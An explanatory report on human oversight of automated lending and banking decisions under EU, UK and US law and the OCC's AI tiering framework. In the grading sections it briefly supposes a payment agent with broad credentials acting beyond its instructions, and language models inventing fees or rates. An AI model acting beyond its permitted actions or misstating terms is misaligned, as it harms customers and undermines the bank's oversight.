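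The contract exception may become wider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms use it even when a person could have made the decision. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations with the European Parliament will not start until the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, lenders must follow Article 22 as it stands.

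### When the credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, and each company can then claim that the other holds the explanation. This happened in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU that is usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

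The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not owe OQ an explanation of an automated decision, because it had not made one, and the bank could not explain the score, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

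A credit agency in this position needs its own exception. The contract exception fits poorly, since the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not the agency. German law has a provision on scoring, but the German court doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. The Court did not say what share of refusals makes a score decisive. A score is clearly decisive if a bank refuses 99% of low scorers, but probably not if the bank lends to a third of them after its own checks. Many lenders will fall between these two cases.

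The Court also did not decide when the involvement of a lender's own employee makes a decision based on an internal score a human one. Its reasoning suggests looking at what happens to applicants with bad scores rather than at who signs the letter. It is hard to say that a reviewer who never departs from the score is making the decision. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, because a careful underwriter will also agree with a good model most of the time. A lender that wants to show real human involvement should therefore record what its reviewers looked at, as well as how often they disagreed with the score.

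### What counts as an explanation

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what to contest. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this problem in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved.

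According to the full judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer showed very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

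The Court instead held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. The Court suggested that a company could tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender might write that it would have approved the loan if her existing debts had been £2,000 lower. She can check that against her own records, which she couldn't do with a neural network's weights.

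A firm must explain its model however complex it is, and trade secrets do not automatically excuse it from doing so. A firm that claims secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. A firm that relies on a supplier's model should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain a usable explanation.

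### A right to human review of partly automated lending

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an applicant loses the specific right to a human review if an underwriter is meaningfully involved in the refusal, even if the underwriter relied heavily on a score. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, largely closes this gap for consumer loans. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, though not mortgages, and Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the date it took effect.

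Article 18 of the EU's consumer credit directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The right covers partly automated assessments, such as when a lender calculates a score and passes it to an underwriter, because the article does not include the word "solely". The European Parliament also interprets the law this way in a summary. While legislators were debating the directive, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2021), recommended that consumers be able to obtain a human assessment if a lender used profiling or other automated processing.

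The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If it based the assessment on automated processing, it must also tell her so and inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

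The directive's limits on lending apply to both the model and the human reviewer. Under the same article, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. An underwriter can therefore override the system's refusal because the file omitted the borrower's new job, but not out of sympathy. The directive also forbids lenders from using sensitive data such as health records in the assessment, treating social networks as an external source of information, or relying exclusively on credit history.

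Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will do much for consumers. The doubt has some basis, since Article 18 gives consumers a right to request a review but sets no deadline for it and no standard for the reviewer's competence. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act alongside it.

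A directive also works through national legislation. If a country has not yet passed a law implementing it, an applicant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender. A lender operating in several countries therefore has to check each country's implementing law.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, and systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The insurance entry does not cover motor or home insurance, or the handling of claims.

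The credit entry has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's model for spotting stolen cards is not high-risk under this entry, even if it blocks honest customers. But the exception depends on the system's purpose, so a lender that feeds suspicions of fraud into a credit score would have difficulty claiming the exception for the score. The exception also does not affect the GDPR, so a bank that closes an account automatically after a fraud alert may still owe the customer a human review.

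Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system or puts its name to it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the deployer, which in lending is usually the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

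Article 14 introduces proportionality by requiring oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A firm must therefore have some oversight of a credit model, but it can choose how to arrange it, and Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan.

These duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed their start for credit and insurance systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as part of a wider package to simplify digital rules. It adopted the AI part of that package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Under the Act's transitional rules, private firms' systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Lenders retrain credit models regularly, so how long their existing models stay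 exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as such a change.

### Why being part of the decision differs from being able to correct it

Article 22 and Article 14 call for different kinds of human involvement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without the person, and corrective if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result.

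A lender might require an underwriter to confirm every refusal, or only give her the power to stop a refusal letter within an hour. The two arrangements look similar on an organisation chart, and on a busy day she may do exactly the same work under each. But when she is ill or overloaded, the first arrangement delays letters until someone can confirm them, and the second lets refusals go out unreviewed.

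A human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can stop it. Baum and Laux also class people over the loop as corrective.

Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR naturally calls for a gate, because a decision is no longer "solely" automated once a person is part of it. But a gate does not guarantee judgement. An employee who must click "confirm" on each of 300 refusals a day may correct none of them. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires people who are prepared and able to intervene. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run corrective arrangement under that Act may protect people better than the involvement Article 22 appears to demand.

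This reading of the two texts is persuasive, but it somewhat understates Article 22. Data protection authorities already refuse to count a token reviewer, so in their interpretation the reviewer must also be able to change the result. The two articles also protect against different failures. Overseers under Article 14 may notice that a model refuses too many self-employed people, but never see the applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment. She needs a person to look at her case, which the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive let her demand.

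Baum and Laux distinguish correction before a decision takes effect from later review that improves future decisions. Her appeal does not fit neatly into either category, because an appeal comes after the decision has taken effect but changes that same decision.

In small firms, the same person often makes decisions and oversees the system. Baum and Laux warn that an underwriter who takes part in every decision may lack the distance to notice that the system is going wrong. They suggest placing a second, independent overseer at a different level of the organisation. If that isn't feasible, the system can show the underwriter where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark. A lender with three underwriters could, for example, ask someone outside the lending team to review the pattern of refusals each month.

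### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The EU prohibits significant, solely automated decisions with listed exceptions, while the UK now generally permits them with safeguards. A UK lender no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for the contract, and can usually rely on an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests. The UK keeps the old approach mainly for sensitive data, where a firm still needs explicit consent or a specific legal ground.

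The safeguards resemble the EU's. The firm must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British applicant therefore keeps most of her recourse, but the lender no longer needs a special justification before it automates.

Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. This puts into statute what the European guidelines had only recommended. But the Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful. Under the provision, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 22A*, anyone judging the matter must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling. The more a refusal depends on a score, the harder it will be for a lender to argue that its employee's involvement was meaningful. The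 reviewer's time, training and authority are surely relevant too, though the Act does not mention them. Ministers can specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count.

This definition matters more in the UK than in the EU. The UK has no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive's right to review partly automated assessments, so an applicant's right to human intervention depends on whether the lender's employee was meaningfully involved. A lender that adds a reviewer can lawfully drop the statutory safeguards for those decisions only if the reviewer has real power to change outcomes, and an applicant may find it very hard to prove whether the reviewer had that power.

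### The American duty to give reasons

In the US, by contrast, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons, but it does not require a human to make or review the decision. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law that forbids discrimination in lending. It also sets standards for statistically sound credit scoring systems, so lenders are plainly expected to use them.

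Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be the principal ones. It is not enough to tell an applicant that she failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. If the refusal was based on a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored. A lender cannot pick a plausible reason from a standard list if the model relied on something else. This limits which models a lender can use, because it cannot comply if it cannot identify the main reasons for a refusal.

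The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties for a lender that relies on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau, disclose the score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, a European lender that refuses almost everyone with a low bureau score could not safely make that statement.

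In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed revising the regulation's provisions on discrimination without intent, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The proposal did not change the duty to give reasons. Individual states can add their own rules on automated decisions.

### The same refusal under three laws

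Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan of £10,000. The lender's system gives her a high probability of default and refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing the application. Her credit file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment.

| Stage | EU | UK | US (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The lender must have an exception under Article 22, and must tell her about the automated decision and its logic when it collects her data | The lender needs an ordinary legal basis if it uses no sensitive data, and must give similar information | The lender needs no special permission to automate |
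| At the refusal | The lender must tell her without delay, disclose the automated assessment, and explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision | The lender must inform her about the decision and, if it relied on a credit reference agency's information, name the agency | The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and give specific reasons or tell her she can request them |
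| If she objects | The lender must explain the assessment, hear her view and have a person review it; the GDPR's usual deadline for requests is one month | The lender must let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision, usually within one month | If she asked for reasons within 60 days, the lender has 30 days to supply them; the credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry |
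| From 2 December 2027 | The lender must also have competent, trained people oversee the AI system, if the Act covers it | No equivalent duty | No equivalent duty |

If an automated system in the EU or the UK refuses an applicant a loan because of a missed payment that isn't hers, she can tell the lender, and a person with the authority to change the decision must consider her objection. That person can still refuse the loan, since her other debts may be too high. In the EU, she can also demand an explanation from the credit agency if the lender followed its score almost automatically.

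In the US, the lender's notice might give late payments as the main reason. That should lead her to the mistake, which she can dispute with the credit bureau. But once the bureau has corrected the file, the lender has no federal duty to look at her old application again. She may have to apply again to the same system.

Suppose instead that an underwriter with the authority to approve her application had spent ten minutes on the file and refused her without noticing the mistake. The EU applicant could still demand a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, because a score formed part of the assessment. The UK applicant would probably lose her statutory right to human intervention, although she could still have the file corrected and complain to the lender. The American applicant would receive the same kind of notice as before.

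None of these laws sets the width of a referral band, the number of files an underwriter may handle in a day, or whether a person should review a refusal before the applicant hears about it. A lender that has a valid legal basis and provides the required recourse can decide these matters itself, using supervisors' non-binding guidance on risk.

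## Grading a decision by its consequences and the system's autonomy

A lender that has met its legal duties still has to decide which of its systems need the most human attention. The usual method is to list the firm's uses of automation, grade each one on factors such as how much damage an error would do and how freely the system can act, and apply stronger controls to those with the worst grades. However, two careful people can grade the same system differently, and a firm can reach a grade that suits its interests without lying.

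### The OCC's four tiers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the US. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework to help its bank examiners assess how banks use AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), no other federal bank regulator had released a framework specific to AI. The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but the term covers everything that agencies previously called AI.

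The framework's main principle is that controls could become stronger as the possible consequences of a system's failure or misuse increase. Examiners may grade each use on seven factors, which Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists as decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Provenance means where the system comes from, for instance whether the bank built it or bought it. The grades lead to four tiers, shown here in condensed form from Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026):

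| Tier | Typical features | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or money | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |
| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision while a person monitors it; moderate to large effect | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts, code that changes internal systems or data access |
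| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; little sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos, research with an agent's help |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; people control it fully; no customer or financial data exposed | Internal productivity tools, general coding help, staff questions |

Lending appears in three of the four tiers. A system that decides loan applications in real time is in Tier 1, one that helps an underwriter decide is in Tier 2, and one that summarises documents for the credit memo is in Tier 3. A bank could use the same language model for all three, so it has to grade each use separately.

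According to the OCC, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. For example, if a short program pays any invoice whose reference number matches an order, a criminal who learns the format can take money from the bank before anyone reviews the payment. A large language model that drafts a memo may make stranger mistakes, but an employee has to read the memo and act on it before a customer loses anything.

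The OCC had already taken a similar view in June 2024, when Michael Hsu, then its acting head, compared the spread of AI in banks with the history of electronic trading, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). In both cases, he said, the technology first supplied information for human decisions, then worked as a co-pilot, and finally acted as an agent. He warned that the consequences of weak controls increase steeply from one stage to the next, and he wanted banks to have controls and clear accountability in place before each move.

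The tiering is circular because human oversight helps determine a system's tier, and the tier then suggests how much oversight the system needs. A bank that wants a lower tier can add an approval step to its underwriting system and describe the system as decision support. If the reviewers approve everything, the risk hasn't changed, but the bank now has a reason to apply weaker controls. The OCC warns against reducing human roles to "a nominal click", and Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions that can support their assessment.

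A bank can avoid the problem by grading each use twice. It first grades the use as if nobody reviewed the system's output, and this grade determines how much protection the use needs. It then grades the use again, counting the reviewer only to the extent that tests show reviewers catch errors.

### What the framework leaves open

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC says it does not expect banks to grade their own AI with it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to a tier. A bank with a Tier 1 payment agent therefore cannot look up whether a person must approve each payment. The OCC suggests only that riskier uses may call for tighter limits on autonomy, more substantial human oversight, more rigorous testing and stronger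 recovery plans.

Banks will probably pay attention to the OCC's framework anyway, because their examiners will. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) predicts that examiners will refer to it when they assess a bank under existing standards. The laws on lending, payments and money laundering also still apply, so a bank that makes a serious mistake in a Tier 1 use may well break one of them.

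An examiner's formal powers are narrower. A "matter requiring attention" is an examiner's formal notice that a bank must correct a weakness. According to Crowell & Moring, since 2 November 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have reserved these notices for actual violations of banking or banking-related law and for imprudent practices that meet the criteria for material financial risk. If a bank's system lawfully but carelessly cuts the card limits of thousands of reliable customers, the bank may lose very little, so the examiner may have no ground for a formal notice even though the customers suffer.

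The OCC also adjusts its expectations to the bank. Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks' Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, at a community bank, examiners should take into account how large, complex and risky the bank is, along with what kind of AI it uses and how freely that AI can act. But an autonomous payment agent can empty a customer's account as quickly at a small bank as at a large one.

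### How the framework fits with the April guidance

Seven months earlier, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is not enforceable either. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because these are new and change quickly, and they planned to ask banks and others for information about both.

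An opinion article in *American Banker*, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agreed that the old rules fitted language models badly but objected that the agencies had removed them without a replacement. It also noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that a document labelled "guidance" is optional. The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap left by the old rules for the banks that the OCC supervises.

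A bank now has to work out which document applies to each system. The April guidance covers conventional credit-scoring models, since it still applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The November framework covers agents built on language models. The simple program that pays matching invoices is harder to place. It is probably not a "model" under the April guidance, which excludes fixed rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that inventories only its models could therefore miss it, even though the OCC uses this kind of system in November to show that simple technology can be dangerous.

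The two documents also measure importance differently. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* bases a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which can be measured by the size of the portfolio, for example. Purpose is what the model is used for and how important that use is. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage the bank's financial risks generally count as riskier.

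This works well for protecting the bank, but it can miss effects on customers. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets has a $20 million portfolio of emergency loans averaging $500. The portfolio is only 0.04% of the bank's assets, so the scoring model has very little exposure. But the model has approved about 40,000 loans and turned down an unknown number of people who may have had nowhere else to borrow. A model that estimates how rising interest rates would affect the bank's bonds is far more material under the guidance, although it makes no decisions about individual customers.

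### Rating each factor

The factors below include most of the OCC's. They also include the number of people affected and their vulnerability, which the OCC does not list separately but could treat as part of customer impact. A scale of low, medium and high is enough, since few firms could justify the difference between a 6 and a 7 out of 10.

Severity is the harm a wrong result does to one person. The firm should base its rating on a bad but believable error, because the average error in most systems is trivial. Severity is low for an irrelevant email, medium for losing access to money the customer could manage without for a few days, and high for losing a home, a large sum or an only bank account.

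Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the firm can put the person back where she would have been. Firms can easily overrate it if they consider only how easily they can change their own records. A lender can reverse a mortgage refusal in minutes, but it cannot get back the house that someone else has bought in the meantime.

The number of people affected depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. If a system decides 2,000 cases a day and a fault affects 1% of them, it will affect 600 people in 30 days, but only 60 if someone notices after three. A firm can therefore improve this rating by monitoring the system better, but it usually can't do much about severity.

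Vulnerability is how hard it would be for those people to absorb an error or contest it. A bank may not know which customers are ill or have no savings, and the law may restrict its use of health data, but it can judge the group as a whole. People with overdue debts are more likely to be vulnerable than people buying shares, so a firm should give a debt collection system a higher rating, even if it knows nothing about the individuals.

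The autonomy rating should cover what the system's permissions technically allow, including which accounts it can reach, whom it can pay, how much and how often, rather than what its instructions say. If staff tell an agent to ask before every payment but give it credentials that allow any payment, only the agent's compliance protects the customer's money from an error. Mayer Brown report that the OCC favours boundaries a bank can test over general descriptions of what a system does, and that an examiner may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Steptoe add that new authority can change an agent's risk even if the underlying model stays the same, so a firm needs to grade the use again whenever it widens the permissions.

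Data sensitivity is the damage that could result if the system leaked or misused the information it handles. It can be high even for a tool that makes no decisions, such as one that summarises medical reports for an insurer's staff. More human review of the summaries would do little to prevent that damage, so the firm should give the tool less data and limit who can see it.

Explainability is how well the firm can trace a result to its reasons. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC ties this factor to legal duties such as the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Explainability also affects human review, since a reviewer cannot easily correct a result she doesn't understand.

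Outside suppliers make a system riskier if the firm cannot see or test what they change. National Law Review points out that a supplier may add an AI feature to software the bank already uses, and the bank may not realize that its risk has changed. The supplier may also depend on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig call these "nested" arrangements and stress that the bank remains accountable for them, even if it has no contract with the company that runs the model. The rating should be high if the supplier can change the system without telling the bank, and low if the bank built the system or can test each new version before using it.

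### Six uses, graded

In each of the following invented examples, the system acts without a reviewer. A bank's system chooses which customers receive an email about a savings account, using text that staff have approved. A fraud model, bought from a supplier, holds suspicious payments for up to a day. A third system reviews all credit cards each month and cuts the limits of customers who look risky. A mortgage system refuses applicants who score badly, and another system closes accounts that it links to money laundering. An agent built on a supplier's language model pays the bills of small businesses, and can pay any recipient up to £5,000 at a time.

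| Use | Severity | Difficulty of reversal | People affected by one fault | Vulnerability | Autonomy and permissions | Data sensitivity | Difficulty of explanation | Dependence on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing offer | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fraud hold | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Card-limit cut | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
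| Mortgage refusal | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Account closure | High | High | Low | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Payment agent | High | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High | High |

Only the payment agent gets a high rating for autonomy and permissions. The other systems also act alone, but each can do just one narrow thing. Account closures are especially hard to explain because the law may forbid the bank from telling a customer that it suspects money laundering. The card-limit system gets a high rating for vulnerability because customers who look risky are often short of money.

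If a bank counts low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 and adds up each row, the total may depend more on the weights it chooses than on the systems. With equal weights, the fraud hold and the mortgage refusal tie at 18. If the bank counts severity and reversibility double, the mortgage refusal leads by 24 to 22. If it instead counts the number of people and the dependence on suppliers double, the fraud hold leads by 24 to 22. A manager could defend either weighting.

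Adding all eight factors together is a mistake because they measure different things. Severity, reversibility, and the number and vulnerability of the people affected describe the harm. Autonomy and permissions determine how easily an error can cause harm, while poor explanations and opaque suppliers make the error harder to find. For example, a marketing tool doesn't become dangerous to customers just because its supplier discloses little about how it works.

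A better approach is to give each use two grades. One describes the harm to an individual and helps a firm decide whether a person should look at single cases. The other describes the harm from a fault that affects many cases and helps the firm decide how closely people should monitor the overall results. The individual grade in the next table adds the scores for severity and difficulty of reversal. A total of up to 3 is low, 4 is medium, and 5 or 6 is high, and the grade goes up one step if vulnerability is high. The grade for a widespread fault combines severity and the number of people affected in the same way.

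| Use | Harm to an individual | Harm from a widespread fault | Closest OCC example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing offer | Low | Medium | Messages an agent sends to customers (Tier 2) |
| Fraud hold | Medium | High | Release of fraud holds (Tier 1) |
| Card-limit cut | Medium | High | Real-time credit decisions (Tier 1) |
| Mortgage refusal | High | High | Real-time credit decisions (Tier 1) |
| Account closure | High | Medium | Handling of money-laundering alerts (Tier 2) |
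| Payment agent | High | High | Autonomous payment agent (Tier 1) |

These rules still contain judgements, such as the decision that high vulnerability is worth one step. But they contain fewer, and a critic can see and dispute each one.

The marketing offer rates lower here than its closest OCC example because staff wrote the email. If a language model wrote a new message for each customer, some messages might include an interest rate the bank doesn't offer, so the system would deserve a higher grade even if it reached the same people. The OCC specifically warns about invented statements on fees, rates and account status.

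The grade for a fraud-hold decision depends heavily on whose harm the grader considers. The OCC's example of a critical use is releasing a hold, which can let stolen money leave the bank for good. Placing a hold protects the bank and often the customer, but an honest customer whose payment is stuck may be unable to pay for a hotel room or a funeral. A bank that grades only the decision to release holds would overlook this harm.

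### Where the schemes disagree

The EU's AI Act treats a system that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk whether or not an underwriter makes the final decision. Under the OCC's tiers, the same system can move from critical to high if it only assists the underwriter. The AI Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk credit category, whereas the OCC puts the release of fraud holds in its top tier. An international bank's strictest duties in the EU could therefore apply to a different model from the one that most interests its US examiner.

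The difference over underwriters matters more. If adding a human reviewer lowers the grade, banks have an incentive to add reviewers, which helps customers if the reviewers are good but only looks reassuring if they are not. Leaving reviewers out of the grade avoids this problem, but then a bank gets no credit for a review process that works.

Regulators also disagree about how much a system's complexity should matter. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines under which firms would assess each AI use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance includes how much autonomy the system has and how much people are involved. The American guidance of April 2026 also treats complexity as a source of risk, but the OCC's November framework plays down technical sophistication.

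These positions can be reconciled. Complexity does not make a wrongful refusal worse for the applicant, but it can make errors more likely and harder to find. A firm should therefore ignore complexity when it judges how bad an error would be, and consider it when it decides how much testing the system needs. The OCC's comparison of the payment agent with the drafting tool is about the size of the harm. If two payment agents had identical permissions, the more complex one would normally need more testing.

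The FREE-AI report, published in August 2025 by a committee that India's central bank set up, starts from a principle rather than a score. Under "People First", the committee wrote that AI should support human decisions but defer to human judgement. It also asked for human oversight of autonomous systems, particularly in medium- and high-risk uses. The OECD's phrase "decision-aid instead of decision-maker" is even stricter if taken literally.

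A rule that reserves the final decision for an officer has one clear advantage over grading, because a firm cannot negotiate for less human involvement. But the rule treats a £300 loan and a £300,000 mortgage alike, and applies even to approvals that no applicant would want to delay. The randomised car-loan experiment also casts doubt on the rule, since underwriters did worse than the machine on the risky and complex loans that a cautious rule-maker would most want them to decide. A fixed rule makes most sense for a few decisions with severe and lasting effects, where even an occasional wrong grade would be unacceptable.

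### Problems with grading

A firm using this method can miss small harms entirely. If a bank's pricing system overcharges 400,000 customers by £2 a month, severity is low, the bank can refund the money, and few people will complain. Yet together the customers lose £9.6 million a year. A bank that graded only the harm to an individual would leave the system alone. The grade for a widespread fault would be medium, which still seems too low for such a sum, so a firm should also estimate the total loss in money wherever it can.

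Adding up financial losses can hide severe harm to one person. Someone who loses her home suffers more than 100,000 people who each lose £2, even though their combined loss might be comparable to hers. Individual harm and total loss should therefore have separate grades, so that a low total does not excuse severe harm to one person and a large total is not overlooked because each person lost little.

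Broad grades can hide differences between the things they group together. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as similarly safe, although it included both ordinary corporate bonds and complicated securities built from risky mortgages. The shared label helped hide the growing danger. A bank with 30 systems graded "medium" could make a similar mistake if 20 of them depend on the same supplier's model, because those 20 may all fail on the same day. Greenberg Traurig advise banks to consider their combined exposure to shared providers when they assess a use.

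Who grades a system matters. The team that wants to launch it usually knows the most about it, but has a reason to prefer a low grade because a high one brings extra tests, documents and delays. The team can get a lower grade without lying if it describes an automatic refusal as a "recommendation", counts a token approval as human review, or rates the average error instead of a bad one. The OCC's examiners can reach their own view, but they will depend heavily on the bank's inventory and records.

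A firm can reduce this bias by having someone outside the team assign the grade and write down the reasons. It can then check the grades against actual outcomes. If a system graded "low" keeps drawing complaints, or customers win most of their appeals against it, the grade was probably wrong. Some errors won't lead to complaints, so the firm should also review a random sample of cases.

A single scale can hide the difference between harm to the bank and harm to the customer, which is the distinction that causes the most trouble. "High impact" may mean that the bank could lose money or that a family could lose its home. The OCC's phrase "customer or financial impact" includes both. For human primacy, potential harm to the customer should set the minimum protection, and the bank can add to it for its own reasons. A system that could do great harm to customers should not be graded lower because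 it poses little financial risk to the bank.

### From a grade to the right amount of involvement

A use with a high grade needs strong protection, but a human reviewer may not provide it. To judge whether human involvement is the right protection, a firm can apply the three parts of legal proportionality and ask whether it is suitable, necessary and balanced.

Human review of account closures passes all three tests. It is suitable because a reviewer can ring the customer, ask where a suspicious deposit came from and learn something that wasn't in the system's data. It is necessary because an appeal after the closure comes too late for someone whose wages go into that account. Balance depends on how much staff time it takes to prevent each wrongful closure. If the system proposes 500 closures a month and each review takes half an hour, the bank needs 250 hours. If 4% of the proposals are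 wrong and reviewers catch half of them, the bank prevents ten wrongful closures a month, or one for every 25 hours of review. That is a reasonable amount of time to keep someone's only account open, so closing accounts with no review would be too little human involvement.

Having staff review every marketing email would be disproportionate. At 30 seconds each, a million emails would take more than 8,300 hours, and the main benefit would be sparing people messages they could delete. Staff can instead approve the text once and check which groups of customers do and do not receive the offers.

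The mortgage refusal has a high grade for both kinds of harm, but an underwriter who sees only what the model saw may add nothing. If so, her review is unsuitable, however serious the decision. The lender could let her ask the applicant for missing facts before refusing. If it is unwilling to pay for that, a clear explanation and a quick appeal may protect more people than a second look at the same file.

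Under the necessity test, a bank that plans to cut 50,000 card limits may not need staff to review every one. It could instead tell customers a week in advance and have staff review only the cases of those who object. The notice gives people time to supply facts or change their plans. It would not suit a customer whose card a thief is using, but the bank can block that card as a fraud measure.

Requiring a person to approve each fraud hold in advance fails the suitability test because the approval would come too late. Customers still need a quick way to get a payment released. A widespread fault is graded high, which is a reason to monitor how many legitimate payments the system stops.

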